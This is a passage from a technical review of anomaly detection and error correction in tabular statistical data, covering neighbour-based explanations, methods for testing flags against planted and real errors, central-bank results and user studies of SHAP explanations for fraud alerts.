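| Neighbour | Columns that differ, out of 23 | Differences outside the 13 amounts of money, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | 22 | 9 |
| Second | 19 | 6 |
| Third | 21 | 8 |
| Fourth | 21 | 8 |
| Fifth | 20 | 7 |

Counting exact matches is a strict test, because amounts are rarely identical and an age of 41 is practically the same as 40. Still, the closest neighbour shares only one value with the flagged record, the client's sex.

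That neighbour also looks wrong. It has repayment delays of four and eight months in adjacent columns, with 0 on either side, so the delay jumps by at least four months in a single month, whether the columns run forwards or backwards in time. The third neighbour has a delay of six months. The false 6 in the flagged record may have led the search to clients with long delays, although one example is not enough to establish this.

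Sattarov and colleagues also plot the compressed records on a two-dimensional map. Their denoising network groups the anomalies in a single cluster, whereas an ordinary autoencoder scatters them. They see this as an advantage because experts can browse the cluster. It may be a drawback for a neighbour search, because the records closest to an anomaly may be other anomalies unless the search excludes them.

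Anomalies that are close together on such a map may not have the same cause either. Su and colleagues found about 100 anomalies with identical scores, many of them close together on a map. They examined six, and a different set of genes distinguished each one.

### A simulated test on fraud alerts

Weerts and colleagues compared four distances for finding past cases:

| Distance | When two cases count as similar |
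|---|---|
| Column values | Their values are close |
| Shapley values | Their columns contributed similarly to the model's scores |
| Values with global weights | Their values are close in the columns that matter most across the whole table |
| Values with local weights | Their values are close in the columns that matter most for the current alert |

Past records with similar column values may not be ones the model treats similarly. If a decision tree first splits on whether an amount exceeds $10,000, two payments that differ only slightly in amount can end up in different branches. The model's errors on one would then be a poor guide to the other.

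The tool plots the neighbours as points around the alert. Distances on the plot roughly match the dissimilarity between cases, and colours show the true outcomes. The analyst chooses how many neighbours to see. The tool can use one distance measure to find the neighbours and another to place them on the plot, which gives 16 combinations.

To compare these combinations, the researchers simulated an analyst who trusts closer neighbours more. If neighbour *j* is at distance *d<sub>j</sub>*, and *y<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if it belongs to the class that triggers alerts and 0 otherwise, the analyst's confidence in the alert is

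confidence = Σ (*y<sub>j</sub>* / *d<sub>j</sub>*) / Σ (1 / *d<sub>j</sub>*)

Suppose a fraudulent payment is at distance 1 and two legitimate ones are at distances 2 and 4. The weights are the inverse distances, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the confidence is 1 / 1.75 = 0.57. If distance were ignored, it would be 1 / 3 = 0.33. An identical past case has a distance of 0, which the researchers replaced with a very small number so that this case gets most of the weight but the others still count.

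The experiment used random forests, which combine many decision trees, on three public datasets (Adult, Churn and Phoneme) and real fraud data from a Dutch bank. The researchers ranked new alerts once by the simulated analyst's confidence and once by the model's own score, then checked which ranking better separated true alerts from false ones. They repeated this with between 1 and 500 neighbours.

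On Churn, Phoneme and the fraud data, the simulated analyst mostly beat the model's score, though on Phoneme and the fraud data the analyst typically needed at least about 20 neighbours to do so. On Adult, the analyst did worse on average and beat the model only within a narrow range of neighbour numbers. Using Shapley values both to find neighbours and to place them on the plot worked best on every dataset except Churn. On Churn, plain or locally weighted column values were best for finding neighbours, and locally weighted values were best for placing them. Ignoring distance gave the worst results on all four datasets.

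These results depend on people interpreting neighbours as the formula specifies. Real analysts may look only at the nearest point, or disregard outcomes that contradict their first impression. The simulation shows how much useful information the neighbours contain, but it does not measure how much of that information people use.

The models were also classifiers trained on known outcomes, whereas an anomaly detector usually has very few. In the Bundesbank's securities test, about 0.13% of flagged records were known outliers. Twenty alerts drawn at random from such a list would include a known outlier about 2.6% of the time. A good search would include one more often, but most plots would probably still show a single colour.

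Four Rabobank fraud analysts tried the tool while thinking aloud. On average, they rated its usefulness 5.64 out of 7 and its ease of use 5.96. Their comments suggested that the plot showed them intuitions they already had about which detection rules to trust. Weerts and colleagues therefore expect it to help most with cases where an analyst has no such intuition yet. The ratings show that these analysts liked the tool, but the study had only four participants and no comparison screen, so it doesn't show whether the tool improved their decisions.

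### Distances that match human judgement

Similarity also depends on who is comparing the records. In an example from *Human Preference aligned Tabular Similarity* (Hoppe, Franz and colleagues, 2026), an engineer may call two machine parts similar because of their shape, while a purchaser may call them similar because they come from the same supplier. In a securities table, someone checking currencies and someone checking prices would likewise want to see different past records.

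The pilot study used a table of support tickets from a business system. Three people each rated the same 120 pairs of tickets on a four-point scale from "identical" to "not similar". All three gave the same rating for 63 pairs, or 52.5%. They gave three different ratings for five pairs.

Hoppe and colleagues then tested ten embeddings, which turn each record into a list of numbers. They checked how often the ticket a person had rated as more similar was also closer in the embedding. The results ranged from 79% to 93%, while guessing would give 50%. No embedding was clearly best for everyone, and for one of the three people the top two differed by a single comparison. They had used one embedding to select all the pairs, so the study did not test records that another embedding might have found.

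Instead of choosing among existing distances, one can learn a distance from human judgements. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, showed people a reference image and two others, and asked which of the two looked more similar to it. For each answer, the network's loss includes

max(distance to the chosen image − distance to the other image + 1, 0)

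This term is zero when the chosen image is closer by at least 1. A second, equally weighted term rewards correct classification. In experiments, people classified images more accurately with neighbours from this network than with those from an ordinary classifier.

The second term matters because people may judge similarity by irrelevant features. Liu and colleagues simulated a person who compared fictional insects only by tail length and texture, which had nothing to do with the species. This simulated person named the right species 57% of the time when shown neighbours from a network trained on similarity alone, and 76% of the time with neighbours from the combined network. A distance for data checking likewise shouldn't copy a reviewer's habit of matching records by fund name if the name is unrelated to the suspicious amount.

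Recent work still uses images. *AlignFace* (2026) collected 8,880 judgements of overall face similarity from 78 people, who took a median of 23 minutes each. It also collected 72,450 judgements about single attributes. Comparing table rows with a hundred columns would take far longer, and the answers might not apply to a table with different columns.

Adjusting the column weights to suit the question takes less work. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites a 1986 finding that simple distances can match human judgements very well if each dimension has a weight suited to the context. Hiding the flagged cell is an extreme case, because it gives that column a weight of zero. One can also learn the weights of the remaining columns.

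The Canadian census weights the columns it uses to match records with donors. Stelmack, of Statistics Canada, writes that the choice and weighting of these columns can greatly affect the quality of imputation. Subject experts used to make most of these choices, but for some immigration questions in 2016 the agency used an algorithm called Relief. Relief compares similar records and gives a column more weight if its values tend to differ when the outcome differs, and less if they differ when the outcome is the same. Khuu (2025) reports in *The Usage of the Relief Algorithm for Edit and Imputation* that Relief generally improved on earlier methods across several census topics.

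Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025), in *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, weighted columns by their overall importance to the model and found similar past records with cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two records. They used these records as a background set for SHAP, which made its explanations about 38% less variable. They did not show the records to reviewers. Plain cosine similarity could mislead reviewers because it ignores size, so it treats (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (4, 4, 4) as identical.

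### How many records, and how much of each

The fraud simulation favours 20 or more neighbours, but few people can compare 20 wide rows. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, point out that people can take in a picture at a glance but must read a 500-column row one value at a time, and soon have more values than they can hold in memory. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) also warns that neighbours with many columns may be too complex for people to interpret directly.

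A screen can show a few records in full and summarise many more. If 30% of past alerts like the current one turned out to be errors, five neighbours would include no errors about 17% of the time, which could wrongly reassure the reviewer. With 20 neighbours, this would happen less than 0.1% of the time. The screen could report "6 of 20 similar alerts were errors" and show only the closest few in full. For a numerical cell, it could plot the 20 neighbouring values next to the reported one.

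It can also leave out columns. Karolczak and Stefanowski recommend small groups of columns with specific value ranges that together form a recognisable concept. For example, a large floor area, a central location and a recent year of construction suggest a luxury property. They acknowledge that no existing network can find such groups in tables of every kind, and that extending the idea to anomaly detection is an open problem. They support their recommendation mainly with psychological theory and studies of other kinds of data.

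Su and colleagues take a simpler approach. They find the ten normal records closest to an anomaly, identify the group these records belong to, and plot the anomaly against that group in at most three columns. For the misreported holding, a compact view would show the three amounts and perhaps the currency, with the other columns available on request.

### A close record with the opposite outcome

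If all the similar past records shown have the same outcome, the reviewer sees evidence for only one conclusion. Liu and colleagues distinguish between justifying a prediction, by showing the closest example with the predicted label, and neutral support, which shows the closest example from each class and hides the prediction. For a flagged record, neutral support would mean showing the closest confirmed error and the closest alert that a reviewer dismissed.

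Suppose the closest confirmed error had a misplaced decimal point, while the closest dismissed alert was a holding in Japanese yen. The holding's value in yen was correctly much larger than its other amounts. By comparing the two records, the reviewer can see that the currency needs checking.

The screen must show how close each past record is to the flagged one. Confirmed errors are rare, so the nearest one may have little in common with the flagged record, yet look like equal evidence when it appears beside a close match. Some researchers combine the two records' distances from the flagged record into a ratio called a trust score. Weerts and colleagues object that a single number prevents users from checking the comparison against their own knowledge.

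Deliberately choosing a distant opposite case would also be wrong. Liu and colleagues tested showing people the closest example of the predicted class alongside the furthest example of the other class. This pushed people towards the prediction, and the researchers advise against it in practice because it encourages over-reliance.

An opposite case can also differ in category instead of outcome. In one dataset, the most unusual record had one type label, but its ten closest normal records all had another, so Su and colleagues compared it with records of both types. If a holding is labelled "bond" but all its neighbours are shares, showing only bonds would hide the possibility that the label is wrong.

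### Duplicates, age and confidentiality

Monthly tables contain many near-copies, so the five closest records to a holding may be the same holding in the five previous months, from the same bank. A reviewer may count them as five independent confirmations, although all five may repeat the same error. Showing at most one record per holding, and preferably records from several banks, would prevent this. The holding's own history is worth showing in a separate row, because a sudden change is informative.

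Banff can limit how often a donor supplies values to other records. A similar limit would suit precedents, because a wrongly resolved case shown beside hundreds of alerts can mislead reviewers each time.

Old records can mislead when reporting rules, prices or fraud schemes have changed. Weerts and colleagues suggest a time filter or colours that indicate age. Removing old records altogether leaves only recent ones, which are the least likely to have been verified. The display should therefore show each record's date and verification status.

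Showing real records can also reveal confidential data. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that explanations by example are easy to understand but can breach privacy. This is unavoidable in some methods. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) analyses one that shows the user the training records that most influenced a result.

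Karolczak and Stefanowski propose artificial examples with mathematical limits on how much they reveal about any real record. These examples could illustrate normal values, but they cannot serve as precedents because nobody investigated them.

Showing similar records adds little risk when reviewers already have access to the whole table. But if a reviewer sends the screen to a reporting bank with an inquiry, the similar records may reveal competitors' holdings. The inquiry can instead include the bank's own past records and a range for the rest of the market. If only two or three banks hold the security, even a range can reveal a competitor's figure, so the reviewer should leave it out.

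## Testing flags and expected values against known errors

Testing cell flags and expected values requires records with known errors and known true values. An institution can introduce errors into clean records or compare past reports with their corrected versions. Introducing errors is easy and gives exact results, but only for artificial errors. Results on real errors can be very different. The denoising autoencoder behind the Bundesbank dashboard detected artificial errors well but real ones poorly.

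### Corrupting clean cells at random

In 2022, Sattarov and colleagues knew of no public table with labelled cell errors, so they created errors in three public tables. They trained on 70% of each table and tested on the rest. They corrupted 3% of the test records with the same large random noise and false categories as in training. In the credit-card table, this made about 0.8% of all cells wrong.

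Eduardo and colleagues selected between 1% and 50% of the records, then corrupted 20% of the cells in each, so that between 0.2% and 10% of all cells were wrong. In their main tests, they corrupted numbers by adding noise from a normal distribution whose standard deviation was five times the column's. They also tried Laplace, log-normal and mixed noise.

For categories, they drew the false value with a probability proportional to *p*<sup>*β*</sup>, where *p* is the category's share of the column and *β* is 0, 0.5 or 0.8. Suppose 80% of holdings are in euros, 15% in dollars and 5% in pounds, and the test replaces a euro entry. Dollars and pounds are equally likely to be the false value when *β* = 0, but dollars are drawn 71% of the time when *β* = 0.8. A higher *β* makes the errors harder to find because the false values are more common.

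Noise on this scale makes many errors easy to find. If a column is normally distributed, 56% of the numbers corrupted in the main tests of Eduardo and colleagues lie more than three standard deviations from the column's average, compared with 0.3% of clean numbers. Checking for such outliers in that column alone would find more than half of its errors. But about 16% of the added noise is smaller than one standard deviation, and some of the affected cells are so close to correct that even a very good method will miss them.

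### Errors that random noise leaves out

Real mistakes can produce ordinary values. Suppose market values average €1 million, with a standard deviation of €5 million because a few holdings are huge. A bank that mistakenly reports a €500,000 holding in thousands enters 500, which moves the cell by only 0.1 standard deviations. The opposite mistake, entering 500 million, moves it by 100 standard deviations, and almost any detector would flag it.

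Swapped columns can be impossible to find. In the running example, all pairs of columns have the same correlation. If the values are also jointly normal, a record with its market and nominal values swapped is as likely as the original, so no model of that table could detect the swap. A value copied from last month's report is also hard to catch, because it was correct a month ago and probably still fits the rest of the record. Finding it requires comparing records over time.

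*A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) defines 35 types of errors and error indicators, grouped into missing, incorrect and redundant data. Most test recipes cover only a few of them. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) uses a broader recipe than most, with typing errors, two kinds of missing values, swapped cells and random noise. But it corrupts 10% to 30% of the cells. In a table with 20 columns, even 10% would leave only about 12% of records without an error, far fewer than in a bank's monthly report.

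Test designers also have to decide where to put the errors. Chandler and colleagues distinguish errors that fall completely at random, errors that depend on another column (one bank may make most of the mistakes), and errors that depend on the cell's own value (large amounts may be wrong more often). In their test, their cleaning tool found almost the same share of the wrong cells in all three cases.

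Knowing the pattern can still help to trace the cause. *MechDetect* (Jung, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) starts from a table and a list of its wrong cells. It trains models to predict from the data which cells are wrong, then compares their performance to identify the pattern. When Chandler and colleagues tested it on numerical columns, it recognised random errors 94% of the time, errors that depended on another column 99% of the time, and errors that depended on the cell's own value 73% of the time. An institution with a log of past corrections could use the method to decide where to plant test errors.

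Some errors are visible only across many records. *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) found that language models could correct errors in single values or rows but struggled with shifts, trends and biases that spanned many rows. A test that damages cells independently would not reveal this weakness.

### Measuring flags

Precision at *K* measures how well a detector selects records:

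P@*K* = (number of truly anomalous records among the *K* highest-scoring ones) / *K*

Sattarov and colleagues set *K* to the number of anomalous records in the test data. Reviewers would do better to set it to the number of records they have time to check.

Average precision measures the cell flags in one column. One sorts the column's cells by the model's confidence that they are wrong and goes down the list:

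AP = Σ (*R<sub>i</sub>* − *R<sub>i−1</sub>*) × *P<sub>i</sub>*

*R<sub>i</sub>* and *P<sub>i</sub>* are the recall and precision for the first *i* cells. Sattarov and colleagues print the recall formula for both, evidently by mistake. If a column has two wrong cells, ranked first and third, its average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83. Random guessing gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of wrong cells in the column, so a score that is excellent when errors are rare can be poor when they are common.

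Sattarov et al. and Eduardo et al. average this score over the columns, so it doesn't test how well a model ranks the cells within a record. A model could rank the cells in every column perfectly and still give every currency a higher confidence than every amount, and the reviewer would then always start with the currency.

The mean reciprocal rank tests the order within a record. For each of *N* records, one notes the rank of the first truly wrong cell:

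MRR = (1/*N*) × Σ 1 / rank<sub>*i*</sub>

If the wrong cell comes first in one record, second in another and fourth in a third, the result is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.58.

### Measuring expected values

For numbers, the usual measure is the squared distance between the true and expected values, divided by the column's variance and averaged over the *n* wrong cells:

error = (1/*n*) × Σ (true value − expected value)² / variance

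If errors fall at random, always suggesting the column's average gives an error of about 1. A useful model should score well below that.

For categories, both papers use the Brier score:

error = (1/2*n*) × Σ Σ (*t<sub>c</sub>* − *p<sub>c</sub>*)²

The inner sum is over the categories. *t<sub>c</sub>* is 1 for the true category and 0 for the others, and *p<sub>c</sub>* is the model's probability for that category. If the true currency is pounds and the model gives euros 0.48, pounds 0.45 and dollars 0.07, the error is 0.27. A model that is certain of the wrong currency has an error of 1.

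Known errors cover only cells that are wrong, so they don't show how often the model would replace a correct value with a false one. A test should also check the expected values for correct cells.

Scores for automatic repairs can hide bad suggestions too. When a program replaces one wrong value with another, *TabClean* counts a missed error but not a false change. Suppose a program changes all 100 wrong cells in a table, gets 60 right and leaves the correct cells alone. By this rule, its precision is 100% and its recall is 60%, although 40 of its 100 suggestions were wrong.

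### Why precision depends on how common errors are

Suppose 1,000 flagged records have 20 cells each, and 1,500 of the 20,000 cells are wrong. A detector marks 80% of the wrong cells and 5% of the correct ones. This gives 1,200 true marks and 925 false ones, so the precision is 1,200 / 2,125, or 56%. The reviewer sees about two marks per record, and 300 wrong cells have no mark.

The same detector gives very different results when errors are rarer:

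| Cells checked | Wrong cells | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 925 | 56% |
| 20,000 | 150 | 120 | 993 | 11% |
| 2,000,000 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 99,925 | 1.2% |

The last row shows what would happen if the 1,000 records came from a table of 100,000, the other records had no errors, and the detector marked cells throughout the table. Selecting suspicious records first helps, provided that this step doesn't discard many of the errors.

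A test with 10% wrong cells is a poor guide to precision in a table with 0.1%. If the errors are of the same kind, the detection rate and the false-flag rate may carry over, and one can then use them to recalculate precision for the expected number of errors.

### The denoising autoencoder on artificial and real errors

Sattarov and colleagues compared the denoising autoencoder with several simpler methods. The table gives average precision for categorical cells, then for numerical cells. The "single columns" method judges each value only by how common it is in its own column.

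| Table | Single columns | Autoencoder trained on clean data | Denoising autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card clients | 0.54 / 0.44 | 0.62 / 0.48 | 0.82 / 0.62 |
| Personal incomes | 0.19 / 0.63 | 0.26 / 0.49 | 0.54 / 0.53 |
| Online payments | 0.33 / 0.82 | 0.45 / 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| Fund holdings (real errors) | 0.001 / 0.083 | 0.012 / 0.039 | 0.045 / 0.098 |

On the three public tables, the denoising autoencoder clearly beat the ordinary one. But for numbers in the income and payment tables, the single-column method did even better. Sattarov and colleagues believe that some columns in those tables contain little information about the others. The result also fits the arithmetic above, since much of the random noise is extreme enough to stand out without comparing it to other columns.

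On the Bundesbank's fund holdings, the scores fell to 0.045 and 0.098. The denoising autoencoder was still the best method, but for numbers it only slightly beat the single-column check. Precision at *K* for whole records also fell, from 0.83 on the credit-card table to 0.21.

Several things could explain the drop:

- The real errors may not resemble the damage in the network's training.
- Real errors may look more plausible, as with wrong units or copied values.
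- Errors in the holdings may be much rarer in each column, which lowers average precision even for an equally good detector. The single-column score of 0.001 suggests that this is true of the categorical columns.
- The list of known errors may be incomplete. If nobody had caught an error, the test counts a flag on it as false.

An earlier Bundesbank test suggests that the erroneous records themselves were hard to find. Cagala and colleagues tested detectors on fund statistics that appear to be the same data, with errors in 4.6% of about 120,000 records. Guessing would give an average precision of about 0.046, and the best single detector reached 0.097. Combining the detectors with a model trained on known errors raised this to about 0.3. Evidently, many erroneous records had patterns that a model could learn from past corrections, even though they were not among the most unusual records.

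Sattarov and colleagues do not separate these explanations. Confidentiality rules prevented them from publishing descriptive statistics of the holdings, so readers cannot see how many cells were wrong in each column or what kinds of mistakes there were. Planting random errors in the same holdings table, at the same rate as the real ones, could help separate the explanations. If the scores rose sharply, the kind of error would be the main cause of the low scores; otherwise, the cause would more likely be the table or the rarity of errors.

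The paper also leaves open how precise the flags would be at a threshold reviewers could use, and how often the top mark in a record falls on the wrong cell. The results come from one institution's table, so real errors elsewhere may be easier or harder to find.

When an institution tests on its own past corrections, it also has to keep the same mistake from appearing in both the training and test data. If a bank repeats an error every month, a random split puts some copies in both. Cagala and colleagues discuss keeping all of a bank's records on one side of the split, but recommend this only when there are many small groups. Their results were about the same whether they split by date or at random.

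### How accurate the suggested values were

For numbers, the expected values in Sattarov and colleagues' results are less accurate than their cell-flagging results would lead one to expect. They report the logarithm of the error, so always suggesting the column's average would score 0. The denoising autoencoder scored 0.43 on the credit-card table and 11.6 on the fund holdings. If these are plain logarithms of the formula above, its suggestions were on average less accurate than the column's average on both tables, and far less accurate on the holdings.

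A few extreme cells could cause this, because the rebuilt value may keep part of a huge error, and the measure squares each distance before averaging. The typical suggestion could be much better than the average indicates, so a test should also report the median error for each column.

Eduardo and colleagues tested repairs on four public tables: wines, incomes, credit-card clients and images of letters described by 16 measurements. Averaged across the tables, their robust autoencoder had the lowest error at every level of corruption, and its lead was greatest when few cells were wrong. But separate networks that each predicted one column did equally well on the incomes and slightly better on the letters, where the autoencoder treated every column as categorical.

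The comparison was demanding because the training data contained errors, whereas Sattarov and colleagues could train on clean records. Also, as in the detection tests, only the competing methods used labelled errors for tuning. The method's advantage held across six combinations of noise, but all six damaged randomly chosen cells. The study therefore doesn't show how well the method would repair swapped columns or a mistake that a bank makes repeatedly.

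Eduardo and colleagues repeated the corruption five times and also found that results varied most at the lowest noise levels, where there were few errors. An institution that plants only a few dozen errors should repeat the test with different errors before choosing between two methods.

### Recent benchmarks with real errors

More public tables with labelled errors are now available. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 13, with error rates from 0.01% in sensor readings to 34% in company records. One contains 150,000 credit records, with errors in 2.3% of the data. None of the 13 is a table of securities holdings.

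TableEG is a language model that was trained on such tables to generate realistic errors. An older program, BART, might change the film title "Forrest Gump" to "Forrest GumX", which few people would type. TableEG might replace it with the title of another real film. On flight data, the distribution of TableEG's errors across columns was 82% similar to that of the real errors, compared with 35% for BART. On beer data, the figures were 40% and 16%, so even TableEG often put errors in the wrong columns.

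Liu and colleagues then ran existing detectors on generated and real errors and concluded that the results were close, although for some tables they were not. The detector Raha had an F1 score of 0.59 on generated errors in a marketing survey, but only 0.36 on the real ones. For company records, the scores were 0.96 and 0.84. Generated errors may therefore still be too easy to detect, so a test should include real ones wherever possible.

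*Auto-Test* (2025) uses errors from real spreadsheets. People labeled every wrong value in 1,200 random columns from files on the web, and only 47 columns, or 3.9%, contained any. The benchmark also tests whether a detector flags nothing when a column has no errors, which *Auto-Test* describes as crucial for winning users' trust. Because each column is tested separately, the benchmark can't cover errors that only show up in combination with other columns.

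### Results at central banks

The Bank of Thailand receives about 25 million credit records a month. In *A Scalable, Explainable Machine Learning Approach for Granular-Level Credit Dataset's Quality Assurance*, Yodpinyanee, Nimitsurachat and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on five kinds of inconsistency that analysts had found in this data. These included loans in default whose reported probability of default was 50% or less, and credit lines of at least 300 million baht for small firms.

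The best method was a version of ECOD that scores random combinations of columns. For every kind of anomaly, it ranked a correct column in its top three for more than 70% of the anomalous records it found. Each anomaly involved two of the 17 columns, and either counted as correct, so a random ranking would succeed about 33% of the time. The mean reciprocal rank was between 0.45 and 0.98, compared with 0.25 for a random ranking.

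The test was easier than daily use. The researchers left real values unchanged, but removed borderline records, such as loans in default with a reported probability between 50% and 80%. They also removed many ordinary records so that anomalies made up 5% of the data, whereas the published figures imply about 1% before this step. Each detector could flag 10% of the records, which would mean 2.5 million alerts a month. Yodpinyanee and colleagues do not report what share of flags banks confirmed as errors, and the system was not yet in production.

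The European Central Bank has such figures for its checks on money market trades, in which banks lend to each other and to other large institutions for up to a year. Boscariol, Ferreira and Accornero, in *Enhancing data quality controls on money market transactional data*, describe four detectors that select suspicious trades every day. The staff ask the reporting banks about at most four trades a day. From 2020 to 2023, the banks confirmed these shares as wrong:

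| Detector | How it selects trades | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Random cuts separate the trade quickly | 1.7% |
| HDBSCAN | The trade is far from any dense group | 6.3% |
| XGBoost | The trade resembles past errors | 15% |
| Regression | The interest rate is far from its expected value | 17% |

The best detector, the regression, was wrong about five out of every six times it flagged a trade. But errors made up only 0.03% of the roughly 1.5 million trades in the training data. If the share is similar among new trades, the regression was more than 500 times better than random selection at finding errors, and the isolation forest was more than 50 times better.

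The regression predicts a trade's interest rate from the reporting bank, the type of counterparty, the length of the loan and the amount. Each flag therefore concerns the interest rate cell and comes with an expected value. The regression's success suggests that a simple model of one important column, built with knowledge of the market, can be more useful than a general search for unusual records. But the regression cannot find errors that leave the interest rate plausible.

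The daily quota also lowers the hit rates, because the highest-scoring trades go to the banks even on days when none looks very suspicious. Hit rates depend on data quality too. More than half of the regression's flags were correct in the second and third quarters of 2023, but the rate then fell. Boscariol and colleagues attribute the fall to banks reporting more accurately after the earlier inquiries, so a falling hit rate can mean that the checks have improved the data.

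These figures are for whole trades, so for the other three detectors they don't show whether the explanation sent with a flag identified the cell containing the error. They also don't show how many errors all four detectors missed, because nobody checked the remaining trades. Random checks would hardly help, because at an error rate of 0.03% the staff would have to check about 3,300 trades to find one error. A more practical way to estimate missed errors is to plant realistic errors in a copy of each day's data and count how many reach the list of four.

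## Whether flags and suggested values improve decisions

Tests against known errors measure how often a flag or an expected value is right, but not whether it helps reviewers make better decisions. Most experiments that do test this use fraud alerts or something similar. People see a record and a model's score, with or without a list of the columns that contributed most to the score. The list did not make people significantly more accurate than the score alone in any of the four studies below. No published experiment seems to have tested expected values for flagged cells, but research on pre-filled answers suggests that people often accept wrong ones.

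Unlike data reviewers, participants in the four studies worked with classifiers trained on known outcomes, not anomaly detectors. They also judged each record as a whole and did not have to find a wrong cell in it. Cell flags could therefore still save a reviewer time when searching a wide record, even if they don't help the reviewer decide whether to accept or dismiss an alert.

### Students judging alerts with Shapley values

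Before testing their tool for similar cases at Rabobank, the same researchers tested explanations of single columns. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) reports two experiments with 159 participants, mostly students, who were asked to tell true alerts from false ones. Participants always saw the record and the model's confidence score. For some alerts they also saw each column's SHAP value.

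In one experiment, 102 undergraduates used five columns of census data to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged the same ten alerts twice, first without SHAP values and then with them. They were right 59% of the time without the values and 61% with them. A statistical test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points. In a separate round, the students rated their mental effort almost the same with and without SHAP values, at 4.8 and 4.7 on a nine-point scale.

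This is stronger evidence than a failure to find a difference, but the task involved only five columns, which anyone can read without help, so the explanations could add little. The students had also answered once before they saw the SHAP values, and some may have been reluctant to change their minds.

The other experiment partly avoided both problems. Its 57 participants judged from 13 columns of data whether secondary-school students would pass mathematics, and saw each alert only once. Again there was no significant difference, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds of a correct answer runs from about half to 2.6 times the odds without SHAP values, so the explanations could have helped or harmed considerably.

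Weerts and colleagues found that SHAP values changed what people paid attention to in five of 14 alerts. For one student's record, 11 of 29 participants who saw SHAP values mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of 20 who didn't. They found no alert where people stopped considering a column they would otherwise have used. A cell flag would probably attract attention in the same way, which helps only if it marks the right cell.

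After the census experiment, the students wrote group reports on how they had decided. They cited the values in the record most often, followed by the model's confidence score. When a SHAP value seemed unreasonable, they typically adjusted the score mentally. One group discounted a low score because a capital gain had lowered it, whereas they expected a gain to suggest a high income. Weerts and colleagues worry about this reliance on the score, because such scores frequently don't match how often the model is right. The same concern applies to the confidence bars on the Bundesbank dashboard, which are not probabilities either.

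### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts and 1,300 real payments to an online retailer. All of the payments were hard for the retailer's model to classify. The researchers chose a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

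The analysts first saw only the payment data, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation listing the six of 111 columns that had contributed most to the score. The researchers calculated the contributions with SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees.

The analysts were most accurate with the data alone, at 62%. With the score, their accuracy fell to 51%, though they decided about 15 seconds faster. With both the score and explanations, accuracy was between 57% and 60%. The drop with the score was significant only at the study's lenient 10% threshold, and the partial recovery with explanations was not significant.

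In 2024, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, published a new study with the same three analysts, retailer and model. They changed the design to make it more like the analysts' daily work:

- They kept the real share of fraud among reviewed payments, which was 15%.
- Analysts could pass a payment on to a senior colleague instead of accepting or declining it.
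- Each condition had 500 payments, instead of 200 or 300.
- Two new conditions had fake explanations. One listed random columns, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the seconds in a payment's time stamp.
- The main outcome was the money lost through wrong decisions.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy and time in 2021 | Accuracy and time in 2024 | Money lost in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
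| Data only | 62%, 60 s | 77%, 79 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51%, 45 s | 82%, 51 s | 8.9% |
| The same with SHAP | 60%, 46 s | 82%, 67 s | 9.7% |
| The same with TreeInterpreter | 57%, 43 s | 81%, 66 s | 10.0% |
| The same with LIME | 59%, 50 s | 83%, 58 s | 11.6% |
| The same with random columns | not tested | 83%, 56 s | 9.0% |
| The same with irrelevant details | not tested | 81%, 62 s | 9.7% |

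The last column gives the loss as a percentage of what the retailer would have earned with perfect decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues assume that blocking a legitimate purchase costs 0.8 times its price. This assumes that the customer abandons the purchase half the time and that there is a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times the price (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). Approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its price. A legitimate sale is worth four times its price, including future business.

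Suppose an analyst reviews 100 purchases of $100 each, and 15 are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 85 × $400 = $34,000. Ten errors always mean 90% accuracy, but wrongly blocking ten legitimate purchases costs $800, or 2.4% of that total, while approving ten fraudulent ones costs $3,000, or 8.8%.

This explains why the score raised accuracy by almost six percentage points in 2024 without significantly reducing the loss. With the score, analysts blocked 12% of legitimate purchases instead of 19%, but they caught about half of the fraud either way. Accuracy is also a poor measure when fraud is rare. An analyst who approved every payment would have been right about 85% of the time, which is more than the analysts achieved in any condition.

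Adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve accuracy, the amount of money lost or the share of payments passed on to a senior colleague. SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per payment and TreeInterpreter by about 14. The fake explanations led to similar losses and accuracy, so the analysts evidently gained little from the content of the real ones.

The analysts did notice poor explanations, rating the available information much lower when they saw random columns or irrelevant details. Real explanations also made them more confident. They were sure of their decision in 12% of cases with the data alone and 24% with the score, and real explanations added more than ten percentage points to the latter figure.

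The study could have missed moderate effects because each condition included only about 75 fraudulent payments. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with the real explanations. This difference was not significant, but it gives no reason to think that a larger study would have found a benefit.

### Why the two fraud studies disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusions drastically different from those of the 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues. They write that the earlier study reported a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues describe the gain over the score alone as not significant. The two studies' results on explanations are therefore largely consistent. They differ mainly in the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy in the 2021 study and raised it in the 2024 one.

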